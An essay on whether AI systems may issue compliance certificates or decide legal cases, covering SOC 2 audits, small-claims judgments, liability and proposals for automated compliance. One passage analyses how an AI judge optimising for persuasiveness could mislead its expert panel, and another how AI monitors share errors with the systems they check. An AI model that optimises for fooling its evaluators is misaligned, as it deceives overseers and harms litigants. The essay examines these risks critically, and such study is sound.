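# May AI Certify Compliance or Decide Legal Questions? Arguments, Rules and Evidence

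## What it means to certify or to decide a case

A certification is a formal statement, on which others rely, that something meets a stated standard or law. For example, an auditor reports that a software company's security measures work, and customers rely on the report when they hand over their data. A legal determination is a decision that fixes someone's legal rights, duties or status. Examples include a judge's order that a builder repay a customer, an arbitrator's award and an official's refusal of a benefit.

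Most legal systems let only certain people or licensed firms issue certificates of compliance or decide cases. The accountable signatory is the named person or licensed firm that answers legally or professionally for a certificate or decision. Legal help is similarly restricted. In the United States and elsewhere, anyone who gives legal services without the required licence commits the unauthorized practice of law. AI systems can now draft audit reports, legal advice and judgments. Whether they may also issue them, and so take the place of the auditor, lawyer or judge, is a separate question that depends on what issuing involves.

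### Four operations in one decision

A judge who decides a case finds the facts, interprets the legal rule, applies the rule to the facts and makes the result binding. *A Speech Act Analysis of Judicial Decisions*, by the legal philosopher Carlos Bernal, divides a judgment into similar steps. His example is *Riggs v. Palmer*, an 1889 New York case. Francis Palmer's will left most of his estate to his grandson Elmer. Elmer, who knew about the will and knew that his grandfather wanted to change it, poisoned him. While serving his sentence for the murder, Elmer claimed the inheritance.

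The court had little trouble with the facts but more with the rule, because the statutes on wills, read literally, gave Elmer the property. The will was in force, and the legislature had written no exception for murderers. The court read such an exception into the statutes, relying on their purpose and on the common-law maxim that nobody may profit from his own wrong. A judge who let Elmer inherit on the basis of the literal text would have been practising formalism, which means deciding strictly by the stated legal rule, without regard to sympathy or consequences.

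Once the court had its rule, applying it was a syllogism. Bernal writes it in logical notation, with M for having murdered the testator and G for receiving the property: for every heir x, Mx → ¬Gx; Mp, since Palmer murdered the testator; therefore ¬Gp. A law student could have written the same three lines without affecting Palmer's claim. Palmer lost the estate because the court declared the bequest "ineffective to pass the title to him".

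In *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts*, John Searle calls such utterances declarations. The speaker makes something true by declaring it, as an employer does with the words "You're fired". This requires an institution, such as a court or a church, in which the speaker holds a particular position. On Searle's analysis, judges and umpires make a factual claim and issue a ruling at the same time. When an umpire says "You are out", the claim about what happened at the base may be false, but if the ruling survives any appeal, the player is still out for baseball purposes. Institutions need such rulings because the argument over the facts has to end before anyone can take the next step, such as releasing a prisoner or sending him to jail.

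Whether a judgment is correct is therefore a separate question from whether the person who gave it had the authority to do so. Skill at the analysis can help someone reach a correct judgment, but it does not by itself give them the authority to make one.

### The anatomy of a SOC 2 report

Certificates combine analysis and authority in a different way. One example is the SOC 2 report, an accounting firm's opinion on whether a company's security and related controls meet set criteria. A control is a routine or setting that reduces some risk, such as a quarterly check of who can still log in. According to *System and Organization Controls*, an overview page by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), certified public accountants may provide these reports, and users need them to assess the risks of outsourcing.

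SOC 2 reports come in two types. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. METR's *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2® Type 1)* (2025), for example, covers the platform on which the non-profit tests AI models, and only as of 1 August 2025. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period. The AICPA's *Illustrative SOC 2® Report with Illustrative System Description* (2023) lists the parts of a Type 2 report as management's assertion, a description of the system, the auditor's report, and the tests with their results.

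Discourse (2026), a company that hosts online discussion forums, has a Type 2 report from the audit firm Schellman for the year to 31 May 2026. Management asserts, "to the best of our knowledge and belief", that its description fits the system the company ran, that the company designed its controls suitably, and that the controls operated effectively all year. The auditor then gives an opinion on these three claims.

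Schellman's staff tested the controls by questioning employees, watching processes and inspecting documents, settings and logs. For the control that new employees must pass a background check, they inspected the completed checks for a sample of that year's hires. For the control that a second person must approve new code, they inspected the configuration of the software that enforces it. How many items to sample is a matter of professional judgment. The AICPA's *Trust Services Criteria* (2020), which is used to evaluate controls in SOC 2 work, also warns that applying the criteria in actual situations "requires judgment".

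According to the Discourse report, the company had undertaken to review every quarter who had access to its systems and who could enter its data centres. Schellman checked four quarters for each of these controls and found no review in two of them. It still gave an unqualified opinion that the controls had operated effectively in all material respects. The missing reviews are a matter of fact, while deciding what the access criteria require is a matter of interpretation. Deciding whether customers still have enough assurance when a control lapsed half the time, alongside dozens that did not, is a matter of application, and counting exceptions cannot settle it. Schellman cautions that a deviation in one test is not necessarily a weakness in the system as a whole.

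The firm then puts its name to the answer and makes commitments about how it was reached. Schellman states that it followed the profession's attestation standards, that those standards require it to be independent, and that its evidence was sufficient to support the opinion. It offers "reasonable, but not absolute, assurance". The Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed revisions to examination and review engagements in the attestation standards* explains that an examination, which is what Schellman performed, aims at reasonable assurance that the subject is free from material misstatement, while a review aims only at limited assurance and takes significantly less work. The opinion does not cover the controls of the data centres and cloud hosts that Discourse uses, management's explanation of the missed reviews, or whether the controls will work next year.

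Only Discourse's management, its current and prospective customers and business partners, and regulators may rely on the report, provided that they know enough about the system and the criteria. Anyone else reads it at their own risk and acquires no rights against Schellman. Discourse also relies on such reports itself. Its compliance team reads the compliance reports of its high-risk suppliers every year, and Schellman tested that it had done so. Readers often take such documents for more than they are. A security specialist makes this point in IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), saying that a Type 2 report was never a guarantee of security. The article is about a start-up that a whistleblower accuses of fabricating compliance evidence, which the company denies.

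Unlike a court's ruling, the opinion does not make its conclusion true. If Schellman was wrong that the controls were effective, they were ineffective all along. But by signing the opinion, the firm became answerable for it.

### The anatomy of a small-claims judgment

In England and Wales the small claims track normally takes disputes worth up to £10,000. Suppose a householder sues a builder for £3,000 over a new roof that leaks. Under the Ministry of Justice's *Part 27*, the civil procedure rules for the track, the hearing is informal, the strict rules of evidence do not apply, and the court need not take evidence on oath. The Ministry's *Practice Direction 27A* provides that a district judge will generally hear the case, and it lists what the court usually needs in a building dispute, including the contract, photographs, estimates and invoices. The judge uses this material and what the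 parties say to work out why the roof leaks, decides what the builder's duty of reasonable care required and whether the builder met it, and then either orders payment or dismisses the claim.

The judge must give reasons, normally aloud at the hearing, and may keep them as brief and simple as the case allows. The judge's name is the counterpart of the audit firm's signature. Under the general rules on judgments, also from the Ministry of Justice, a judgment must state the name and judicial title of the person who made it. LexisNexis' *Judgments and orders* adds that it must show its date and bear the court's seal. One exception is a default judgment entered by a court officer, typically because the defendant never responded, which need not carry a name.

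A losing party who missed the hearing can apply for a new one, and one who thinks the judge was wrong can try to appeal. A customer who distrusts the opinion in a SOC 2 report can complain, or perhaps sue, but cannot ask a higher auditor to reverse it. Unlike the customer, the householder and the builder cannot choose whether to rely on the judgment, which binds them both even if one thinks it is mistaken.

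Even here the law controls who may speak for whom. A party to a small claim may bring a lay representative (anyone who is not a lawyer). That person has no right to address the court if the client is absent, after judgment, or on an appeal against the district judge's decision, but the court may still choose to hear them.

### Rules, standards and discretion

How much discretion a decision-maker has depends on the wording of the law. "File within 30 days" is a clear rule, because anyone who knows the two dates can tell whether it was met. "Reasonable care" is an open standard, because the decision-maker must work out what it requires in the circumstances. The provision of Part 27 on missed hearings contains both. The absent party must apply within 14 days of receiving notice of the judgment, and must have had "a good reason" for not attending. Unless the parties dispute when the notice arrived,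 the dates are enough to show whether the application was in time, but the decision-maker must still judge whether a sick child or a cancelled train was a good reason.

A dispute over how to apply an open standard took a small claim against Barclays to the Court of Appeal. Steven Orton sued the bank for about £2,750 over undisclosed commission on an insurance policy, then dropped the claim twelve days before trial because a barrister's fee would have used up anything he won. Each side in a small claim normally bears its own legal costs, unless a party has "behaved unreasonably". A district judge held that Orton had, and a circuit judge dismissed his appeal. The case came before three Court of Appeal judges in July 2026. Lady Justice Cockerill (2026), in *Steven Orton v Barclays Bank UK PLC*, reviews earlier decisions in which courts had declined to give general guidance on the phrase. Those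 courts relied instead on an "acid test", which asks whether the conduct permits a reasonable explanation.

According to one of the passages that Cockerill quotes, calling behaviour unreasonable is a "value judgment on which views might differ" but involves no discretion, because the tribunal is applying an objective standard to the facts. Discretion is the freedom the law gives a decision-maker to choose among several lawful outcomes. A small-claims judge has discretion over procedure, since the court may adopt any method of proceeding that it considers fair, and two judges could run the roof case quite differently without either making an error. The judge has no such freedom when assessing the builder's care and must give the answer that the standard requires, even though another judge might reach a different one.

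Appeal courts allow for this. Under the test in the same judgment, a higher court can overturn such an evaluation only if no reasonable tribunal could have reached it, not just because it would have decided differently. This makes decisions by people or machines harder to score. When two decision-makers disagree on the same facts, the law may tolerate both answers under an open standard, whereas at least one must be wrong under a clear rule.

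That tolerance has limits. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart contrasted law with a game of "scorer's discretion", in which the score is whatever the scorer chooses to announce. According to *Hart on Judicial Discretion*, he accepted that judges have discretion but denied that they have that much.

### Four levels of delegation

An AI system could take over all or part of any of these operations. Four levels of delegation cover the range, and the two examples above show what each would mean in practice.

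| Level | SOC 2 report | Small claim |
|---|---|---|
| AI assists | Software gathers logs and flags missing access reviews. The auditors test the controls and form the opinion. | Software summarizes the contract and invoices. The judge decides and gives reasons. |
| AI drafts and a person signs | Software tests the controls and drafts the opinion. An accountant checks it, and the firm signs. | Software drafts findings, reasons and an order. The judge adopts or changes them. |
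| AI decides and a person hears appeals | The report goes out unread. An accountant looks at it only if someone disputes it. | The order binds at once. A judge considers the case only if a party appeals. |
| AI decides finally | The report goes out, and no person has the power to withdraw it. | The order binds, and no judge can reverse it. |

An automated decision is one that takes effect without a person having considered the individual case. When AI decides a case, the decision is automated even if it can be appealed to a person. Human review means that a person checks an AI output before it takes effect and has the power to change it. An appeal is not human review in this sense, because it comes afterwards and only if somebody asks for it.

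When AI drafts and a person signs, much depends on how carefully the person reads the draft. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. If the audit software had marked all four of Discourse's quarterly access reviews as complete, an accountant who opened the underlying records would have found two missing, while one who trusted the summary would have signed. A high rate of agreement between reviewers and software does not show whether the reviewers are checking, since careful reviewers also agree with a correct draft. If nobody looks at the individual case, the decision is in substance automated, even though a person signed it.

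A firm can also be accountable for a report that nobody has reviewed. It could agree to answer for every report its software issues and pay for the errors, yet employ nobody to read them. People dispute whether a signature on those terms is worth as much as one based on a person's own examination. In *When AI Writes the Number*, Sampath (2026) raises this question about executives who certify company accounts, and asks what gives them a "reasonable basis" for a figure that a model produced.

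The question is which of the four levels is acceptable for a given kind of certificate or legal determination, considering how often the AI system is right, how well people check it, and who is accountable when it is wrong. Arguments of principle, legal texts, experiments, studies of reviewers, working systems, failures and surveys each bear on a different part of this question.

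## Arguments about accountability

The usual argument for keeping a person behind every certificate is that a person has something to lose by certifying carelessly. A careless signatory can be sued, lose a professional licence or, in serious cases, go to prison. These risks give signatories a reason to check before signing, and readers rely on the signature because they know this. An AI system has no money, licence or liberty to lose, so on this argument readers would have no comparable reason to trust its certificate, even though it might be accurate.

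The argument would rule out certificates that AI issues alone, and it also counts against signing an AI draft without reading it. But every step of the argument is open to question.

### Whether the threat of punishment makes signatories check

In the Indian state of Gujarat, severe penalties for bad audits did little to prevent false reports. Since 1996 the state has required certain polluting plants to hire auditors, who visit three times a year and measure emissions. Auditors who file inaccurate reports can lose their certification. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with 473 plants, about half of which stayed under the existing system. Independent measurements at those plants showed that 29% of audits falsely reported pollution below the legal limit. The plants chose and paid their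 own auditors, often at a price below the cost of taking the readings, and the regulator's review of their reports was mostly a formality.

For the other half, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had an independent agency repeat about a fifth of the readings unannounced. In the second year they also tied pay to accuracy. False reports of compliance were 80% less likely than under the old system, and the plants cut their emissions. Because the researchers tested these changes as a package, the experiment cannot show which mattered most. But the formal penalties were the same for both groups, so a penalty evidently gives a signatory little reason to check when the client pays for a good result and nobody is likely to discover a failure to check. The new terms do not require a human auditor, so a regulator could also apply them to a company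 that runs an AI auditor.

Some people think audit partners take more care when they sign in their own names as well as the firm's. In ICAEW's *Shareholder involvement identifying the audit partner*, a working party of the accountants' institute for England and Wales was split on this. Later research is split too. Carcello and Li (2013), in *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature*, studied the British rule that made partners sign. According to a summary in *Impact of the disclosure of audit engagement partners on audit quality*, they found better audits, with fewer of the unusual accounting adjustments that can indicate manipulated profits. *The facade of accountability* compares British companies with those in four European markets that had adopted signatures earlier, and reports more manipulation after the British rule. In the Netherlands, *Audit quality effects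 of an individual audit engagement partner* (2014) found no substantial change.

Firms can also discipline partners whom the public cannot identify. *Consequences of Low-Quality Audits for Engagement Partners*, by Aobdia and Petacchi, studied a period when American audit reports did not name the partner. When a company had to correct its published accounts, the audit firm tended to replace the partner, both at that company and at the partner's other clients. In all the audits these studies cover, someone was answerable at least to the firm, so the studies cannot show what would happen if nobody were.

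The US Department of Justice's investigation of the accounting firm KPMG over tax shelters, from 2002 until 2005, provides evidence on why readers rely on a signature. *The Insurance Hypothesis* (Brown, Shu and colleagues, 2013) found that shares of companies audited by KPMG fell when criminal charges against the firm looked more likely and rose on news of a settlement. The effect seemed to come from clients in financial distress or at greater risk of litigation, whose investors had most reason to want a firm they could sue. The study could not fully exclude other explanations, such as the cost of changing auditors. Even if its interpretation is right, investors valued a solvent firm, whether or not any particular person in it had read the file. Names may still help readers, since *Does the Requirement of an Engagement Partner Signature Improve* (Liu, 2017) found that financial analysts had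 better information after Britain required the partner in charge of an audit to sign by name, partly because audits improved.

The claim that an AI system cannot suffer any of these penalties is correct under current law. An AI system is not a legal person, so nobody can sue it or collect damages from it. This does not settle who should be held accountable instead.

### Liability without a person deciding

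A company could be accountable for the system. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes two existing legal models. Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for an employee's entire share of fault, and a court could treat an AI system's deployer (the company that puts it into use) like the employer. Under strict product liability, a producer pays for harm from a defective product even if nobody can prove negligence, and the European Union applies this to AI products released from 9 December 2026. The American judge Roger Traynor gave the classic justification for strict liability in 1944, which is that a manufacturer can insure against the risk and spread the cost among the public.

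Insurance might even improve on the present arrangement, in which companies still hire and pay the auditors who judge them. *Financial Statements Insurance* (2013) proposes a market in insurance for company accounts partly for this reason. An insurer that must pay for misstatements has a financial interest in the accuracy of the accounts, and it can refuse to cover a firm that does not check its software.

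Even if somebody pays for every error, nobody may have a financial reason to prevent it. Suppose that reading an AI-written audit report properly costs $5,000 and that one report in fifty contains an error that reading would catch. Each error costs customers $1 million, of which they recover $100,000 from the audit firm. Reading would save the firm an average of only $2,000 per report in claims, so a firm that only minimizes its costs will skip it, although reading would spare customers an average loss of $20,000. The firm ignores most of that loss because it does not have to compensate customers for it. The SOC 2 report on Discourse, for example, gives outsiders no rights against the auditor. A person who could be struck off for the same error might read the report anyway, and cannot insure against that penalty.

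Philosophers call such cases *responsibility gaps*. According to *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish gaps in which nobody is to blame, gaps in which nobody can explain to those affected or to the public what happened, and gaps in which nobody is in a position to prevent the harm. Compensation does not close the third kind of gap unless the party that pays also has the means and a reason to look for problems.

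If an AI system cannot legally bear fault, its share does not always shift to the company that deployed it. Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 Americans to act as mock jurors in cases such as one in which an AI system deleted a business's files. Participants divided the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system, and 36% of those who passed the attention checks blamed the system in at least one case. The researchers then told them that the system could not legally bear fault and asked them to divide it again. One participant, who had first assigned 15% to the AI system, raised the victim's share from 10% to 25% and the user's from 35% to 45%, but lowered the deployer's from 40% to 30%.

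In 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, the deployer did not absorb all of the AI's share. Much of this is arithmetic, because scaling up the other three shares in proportion raises each of them a little. Compared with proportional scaling, blame still moved to the victim or user in 26 of 95 answers. The participants were online and judged short written scenarios, and no real jury would put the AI on the list. But the legislature can settle part of the matter beforehand. A 2026 Colorado law, which Nguyen and colleagues cite, divides fault between developers and deployers in certain discrimination cases involving automated decisions.

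### The moral crumple zone

When blame moves to the user, it may land on someone who had little power over the result. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls such a person a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes the reverse, in which the nearest human operator takes the blame and so protects the reputation of the machine and its makers.

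One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level. The operators inferred from another reading that there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, but managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that set off the accident and had chosen not to shut down the reactor to fix it.

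In 2009 ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly the aircraft. They raised the nose when they should have lowered it, and the aircraft stalled. The angle became so steep that the computer treated its readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. The warning sounded again whenever a pilot began to correct the mistake. All 228 people on board died. American news reports concentrated on the pilots, although Airbus already knew about the sensor problem and had begun replacing the parts, but not yet on this aircraft.

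Elish describes certification rules under which a certified autopilot counts as functioning correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, only the pilot can count as having failed. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies the same reasoning to a hospital where a chatbot recommends a harmful drug and the nurse who was supposed to catch the error takes the blame.

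Elish writes about public blame in the United States and leaves legal liability aside. She accepts that automation has made flying much safer, and gives a counterexample. When the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer. The technicians could not have seen the fault, and investigators had traced it to the manufacturer before the story broke.

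The concept still weakens the simple version of the accountability argument. An accountant who must sign AI-drafted reports faster than anyone could read them can be sued and struck off like any other accountant, so the certificate looks properly backed. But the threat of these penalties cannot make the accountant check the reports, because there is no time. Unlike a pilot in a stall, an accountant can refuse to sign, but an employer that has planned its staffing around fast signatures may not welcome a refusal. A named person adds assurance only if that person has enough time, information and authority to reach a different conclusion from the software.

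### The case for automating compliance

Compliance is expensive, and much of the work is reading, comparing and writing. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) argue in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* that AI will make many of these tasks cheap. The two generally disagree with each other about how strictly to regulate AI, and they see cheaper compliance as a way to narrow that disagreement.

They cite large figures. California estimated initial compliance with its 2018 consumer privacy law at about $55 billion. LexisNexis Risk Solutions, a vendor in the field, puts the cost of financial-crime compliance in the United States and Canada at $61 billion. Quality requirements add an estimated 23% to the cost of concrete in nuclear plants and 41% to that of steel. According to another estimate, the average American firm spends 1.34% of its labour costs on regulatory tasks. None of these figures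 measures what AI could save. The last comes closest because it counts working time, whereas most of the extra cost of nuclear steel would remain even if the paperwork became much cheaper.

O'Keefe and Frazier expect AI agents to track changes in the law, turn them into company procedures, file mandatory reports, train staff and correspond with regulators. At companies that develop AI, they also expect agents to handle safety evaluations, much of cybersecurity and automated red-teaming, in which one AI system searches another for weaknesses. They think three kinds of requirement will be hard to automate. Software cannot do physical work, such as guarding a data centre. Some rules require human input, such as having testers try to provoke a model themselves. Software also cannot shorten a fixed waiting period, such as a six-month ban on releasing a model.

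Their main proposal is to pass laws now with an "automatability trigger", which delays a law's effect until AI can do the compliance work cheaply. This avoids imposing today's compliance costs without relying on a promise to regulate later, which may never be kept. In their example, a law penalizes the unauthorized export of models that would substantially help an untrained person engineer a pathogen. It takes effect one month after the US Secretary of Commerce determines that an automated system can identify such models. The system must have false positive and false negative rates of at most 1%, cost no more than $10,000 per evaluation, be available to every regulated firm on fair terms and produce a summary that people can review. All the numbers are placeholders.

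Reviewers would still have work to do even at error rates this low. If 10 models in 1,000 were dangerous, a system at the 1% limits would flag nearly all 10, along with about 10 of the 990 harmless ones, so half of the flagged models would be harmless.

The trigger could also come too late if dangerous abilities arrive before the tools that test for them. In a shorter article, *AI Will Automate Compliance. How Can AI Policy Capitalize?* (2026), O'Keefe and Frazier reply that a system too weak to automate compliance probably poses less risk, at least where the risk grows with general ability. They admit that a minister hostile to the law could delay the determination.

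They would also let firms use automated workflows as evidence of compliance. A firm that properly ran an approved system might face fewer inspections, or be presumed compliant unless the regulator showed otherwise. A firm that fed the system misleading information would lose the protection.

The law professor Paul Ohm goes further in *Toward Compliance Zero* (2025), predicting that compliance costs will fall so close to zero that lawmakers should treat most regulations as imposing no compliance burden. He reviews the duties in the EU's AI Act, including technical documentation, assessments of training data, instructions for users and staff training, and finds that AI can do each of them at least in part. He also cites a Hamburg court's reasoning in a copyright case. The law let website owners forbid data collection if they did so in "machine readable" form, and the court held that ordinary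 written terms could qualify because language models can now read them.

Ohm differs from O'Keefe and Frazier partly in what he counts. His "burden" covers paperwork and the judgment it requires, but not changes to a product or a business. He concedes that AI systems cost money to run, that ambiguous rules will be hard to automate, and that nobody can fully automate a duty to consult the public or obtain a board's scrutiny. O'Keefe and Frazier expect these remaining costs to be larger than he does. They also point out that a forecast of low costs does not settle what a legislature should do before the costs have fallen.

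### Doing the work and certifying it

Nearly everything on both lists is work that a company does or a statement that it makes about itself. In a SOC 2 report, management is responsible for this part. AI could write the system description, collect the logs and draft the assertion without playing any part in the auditor's opinion. Ohm's premise that compliance work is simpler and more routine than other legal work also describes collecting logs better than forming the opinion, which depended on whether two missed access reviews mattered.

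O'Keefe and Frazier's proposals come closer to certification in two places. The system in their trigger would determine whether the law covers a given model, and the approved workflows would give an AI system's output legal weight. If that weight is only a rebuttable presumption, the regulator could still prove a breach. But they also mention a stronger version, in which proper use of the system would be conclusive evidence of reasonable care and would block negligence suits, one of the threats on which the accountability argument depends. The official who approved the system would then in effect be vouching for every firm that used it, based on one examination of the software.

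A better argument for automated certification is that checks are getting cheaper. Auditors sample because inspection is expensive, but software could examine every new employee's background check and every quarter's access review. In the earlier example, a firm skipped a $5,000 reading that would have saved it $2,000 on average. The firm would pay $50 for a second AI system to do the reading if that system caught a reasonable share of the errors.

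### When one AI system checks another

A second system catches fewer errors if it tends to make the same mistakes as the first. Suppose an AI auditor wrongly passes 5% of the companies that should fail. If a second system also has a 5% error rate and its errors are independent, both will pass one failing company in 400. If the second system repeats half of the first one's mistakes, both will pass one in 40. A pass-or-fail certificate makes it harder to notice that both systems are wrong than an open question would, because two systems that wrongly pass a company give the same answer.

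The evidence suggests that different models' errors are far from independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. Models used as graders tended to overrate models weaker than themselves, because they marked wrong answers as correct whenever they would have made the same mistake.

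Better models may therefore help less than their accuracy suggests. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also finds that more capable models make more similar errors, after adjusting for accuracy. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares general language models with specialized decision models as graders and finds that both kinds err in the same places, even in the vendors' higher-tier versions. Its data cannot separate the possible causes, which include similar training, overly literal reading and disagreement among the human raters who set the standard. If the raters disagreed, some of the models' "errors" may be defensible answers.

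None of these studies tested AI auditors on real compliance files. People with the same training also share blind spots, though Kim and colleagues cite research in which language models' responses to creative tasks resembled one another much more than people's did.

The problem would grow if regulators automated too. O'Keefe and Frazier imagine a company's AI system querying the regulator's system for guidance and getting an answer almost at once, though they think many government tasks should stay exclusively human. *AI Oversight, Liability Laundering, and the Risk Managers*, an opinion post on the European Commission's Futurium website, warns that the monitor and the system it monitors may be the same model with different instructions. If so, the regulator's agreement with the company would add very little evidence.

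Using a different vendor's model helps somewhat, but Kim and colleagues recommend measuring each pairing of judge and judged model against answers known to be correct. For a certificate, that means checking the underlying facts directly. The inspectors in Gujarat caught false reports by taking new readings at the same places in the plants. They could not have caught them by rereading the auditors' files.

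## Arguments about legal judgment

Some legal questions, such as whether a builder took reasonable care or which parent a child should live with, depend on judgment as well as facts. A regulator who doubts a pollution audit can take the reading again, but nobody can check the answers to these questions that way. Many lawyers think a person has to make these judgments. Others think a decision should be judged only on its quality, regardless of who or what made it.

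### Weizenbaum's objection and D'Amato's reply

In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote DOCTOR, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, largely by turning patients' statements back to them. It applied simple language rules, yet people confided in it. His secretary, who had watched him build it, asked him to leave the room while she typed to it. Some psychiatrists thought a computer could treat several hundred patients an hour. Weizenbaum was appalled, and in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) he argued that a computer has no body, hopes or fear of death, and that people should not give it "tasks that demand wisdom".

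A year later, a law professor applied the question to courts. In *Can/Should Computers Replace Judges?*, D'Amato (1977) assumes for the sake of argument that scholars have found a method for deriving an answer from existing law even in the hardest case. A jury or similar body finds the facts, an operator types them in, and the computer returns a number. A score near 1 means the law is almost entirely on the plaintiff's side, a score near 0 means a close case, and a negative score means the defendant wins. The same facts always give the same score, so lawyers can enter the facts they hope to prove and see whether the case is worth pursuing.

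D'Amato leaves open who should answer mixed questions of law and fact, such as whether a driver was negligent. The claim over the leaking roof depends on a question of this kind, so someone other than his computer might decide the most important part of the claim.

D'Amato replies to Weizenbaum that most people who need a psychotherapist cannot afford one, so their real choice is between a computer and no help at all. He concludes that anyone who wants to ban the computer should show that it does considerable harm. He offers this as an analogy for courts, but it fits them imperfectly, because a patient chooses to use the program and can stop, while a judgment takes money or rights from someone who may never have agreed to the procedure. An unreliable machine may be better than nothing for a householder who could not otherwise sue, but not for a builder who wrongly has to pay £3,000.

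### Volokh's test

*Chief Justice Robots* (Volokh, 2019) makes the best-known argument for AI judges. Volokh argues that if a system reliably writes opinions that experts regard as sound, courts should in principle accept it as a judge, regardless of how it produces them or whether a machine can be wise.

He proposes a contest named after John Henry, the railway worker of American folklore who raced a steam drill. The system and, say, ten average human judges decide the same ten cases. A panel of experts, such as retired judges, evaluates the opinions without knowing who wrote them. The system passes if it does at least as well as the average human. The humans must come from the pool that the system would replace, so a system meant for a supreme court competes with experienced appeal judges.

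The panel's criterion is persuasion, and Volokh designs the AI judge around it. For each possible result *r*, the system writes the most persuasive opinion it can, *M(r)*, and estimates its persuasiveness, *P(M(r))*. It then chooses the result with the highest *P(M(r))*. On this view, anyone who can build software that writes winning legal briefs already has most of what they need to build an AI judge. Volokh would introduce such software in stages, first as an assistant that drafts opinions and later, if judges consistently adopt the drafts, as the decision-maker. His main worries are practical, especially that people will hack the system or exploit its glitches.

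One objection is that a persuasive opinion can be wrong. Volokh answers that lawyers disagree about what is correct, and that one lawyer may find several answers defensible. He adds that a panel of experienced judges is hard to manipulate, and asks what more anyone could reasonably want than an opinion such a panel accepts.

This answer works better for open standards, where expert agreement may be the best test available, than for clear rules. If a claimant had 14 days to apply and took 16, an opinion that persuades the panel that the claimant applied on time is still wrong. Volokh himself would also score an AI fact-finder against the truth, by testing it on cases that include liars, honest witnesses and mistaken ones.

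Searching for the most persuasive opinion also makes errors in the panel's judgment more dangerous. Suppose 2% of drafts for the wrong side contain a flaw that the panel would miss and that makes them more convincing than any honest draft for the right side. A judge who writes one draft for the wrong side then has a 2% chance of misleading the panel in this way. A system that writes 100 independent drafts for that side and submits the most convincing one has a chance of 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. Rival opinions on the same case would help the panel notice omissions, but somebody would still need to check the citations and the record.

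A deeper objection is that the duty to give reasons is supposed to constrain the decision. A judge who cannot justify a result in legal terms has to abandon it, but a system that can write a good opinion for either side never has to. Human judges also rationalize decisions they have already made, and skilled ones can often write the opposite opinion, so the difference is one of degree. It is still a reason not to treat a well-written opinion as proof that its reasoning produced the result.

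### Mercy and unjust rules

In Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges*, Lord Sumption, a retired justice of the UK Supreme Court, says that judging involves "moral and emotional response" as well as logic. A judge who has been afraid or ashamed may understand a frightened defendant in a way that a computer cannot, and so may choose a lighter sentence or excuse a missed deadline.

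D'Amato asks whether "human judgment" is sometimes a polite name for arbitrariness or bias. For example, a judge may unconsciously favour deferential litigants, a tendency few people would want to preserve. Sympathy creates a similar problem, because a judge may feel more sympathy for people from a familiar background.

Much of what people call mercy is also part of the law. When small claims rules let a court reopen a case for "a good reason", a judge who accepts a sick child as a good reason is applying those rules. An AI system could do this too, if it does not read the rules too rigidly, though some experiments have found AI systems more formalist than judges.

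It is harder to defend a judge, human or AI, who departs from a clear rule because it is unjust, as the court did in *Riggs v. Palmer* to stop a murderer from inheriting. Textualists, who hold that judges should follow the ordinary meaning of the enacted text, distrust such exceptions. Kieffaber (2026) argues in *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism* that textualists should welcome AI judges. He imagines a new democracy in which human legislators write the laws and a language model called Judge.AI applies them. The model also gives advisory opinions, so people can learn how the law applies to them before they act. The legislators can change an unjust law, although in a case like *Riggs* the change might come too late for the other heirs.

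Human judges can also protect people from legislators. A government that passes a cruel law needs many judges to enforce it, and some may resign, delay or read the law narrowly. If one system decides every case, the government only has to control that system. This argument is weak for parking fines but strong for criminal trials and for cases in which the state is a party.

### The claimed right to a human judge

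Some people think that a litigant is entitled to a human judge even if a machine would decide equally well. *Supreme Court president raises alarm over AI deciding legal cases* (Botsford, 2026) reports that Lord Reed, the president of the UK Supreme Court, asked an audience to imagine losing a dispute over a child because an AI system decided against them. He suspected that they would not trust the process. That is partly a prediction about how people would feel, but it also reflects a moral claim that when a court takes away someone's child or liberty, that person should be able to address somebody who understands what the loss means.

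One version of the claim relies on equality between the judge and the person judged. *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* (2024) cites work by the legal scholars Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson, who call this "role-reversible" judgment. A human judge has a stake in how courts treat defendants because he or she could one day be a defendant under the same laws, while an AI system will never stand trial.

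Margaret Satterthwaite, the United Nations Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, holds that a fair tribunal requires a human judge. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, the American law professor Aziz Huq examines several possible grounds for a general right to have a person decide, including accuracy and people's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, and finds that none justifies it. He thinks a right to a well-calibrated machine decision would usually protect people better.

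Huq's criticism is strong against the claim that a person must make every decision. A court officer may already enter a default judgment against a defendant who ignores a small claim, without any judge considering the merits. The criticism is less convincing for the decisions Reed had in mind, because someone can care about who decides whether to take their child away without believing that a person would decide more accurately. A right to a human decision in certain kinds of case is therefore more plausible than a rule requiring one in every case.

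### How the law would develop

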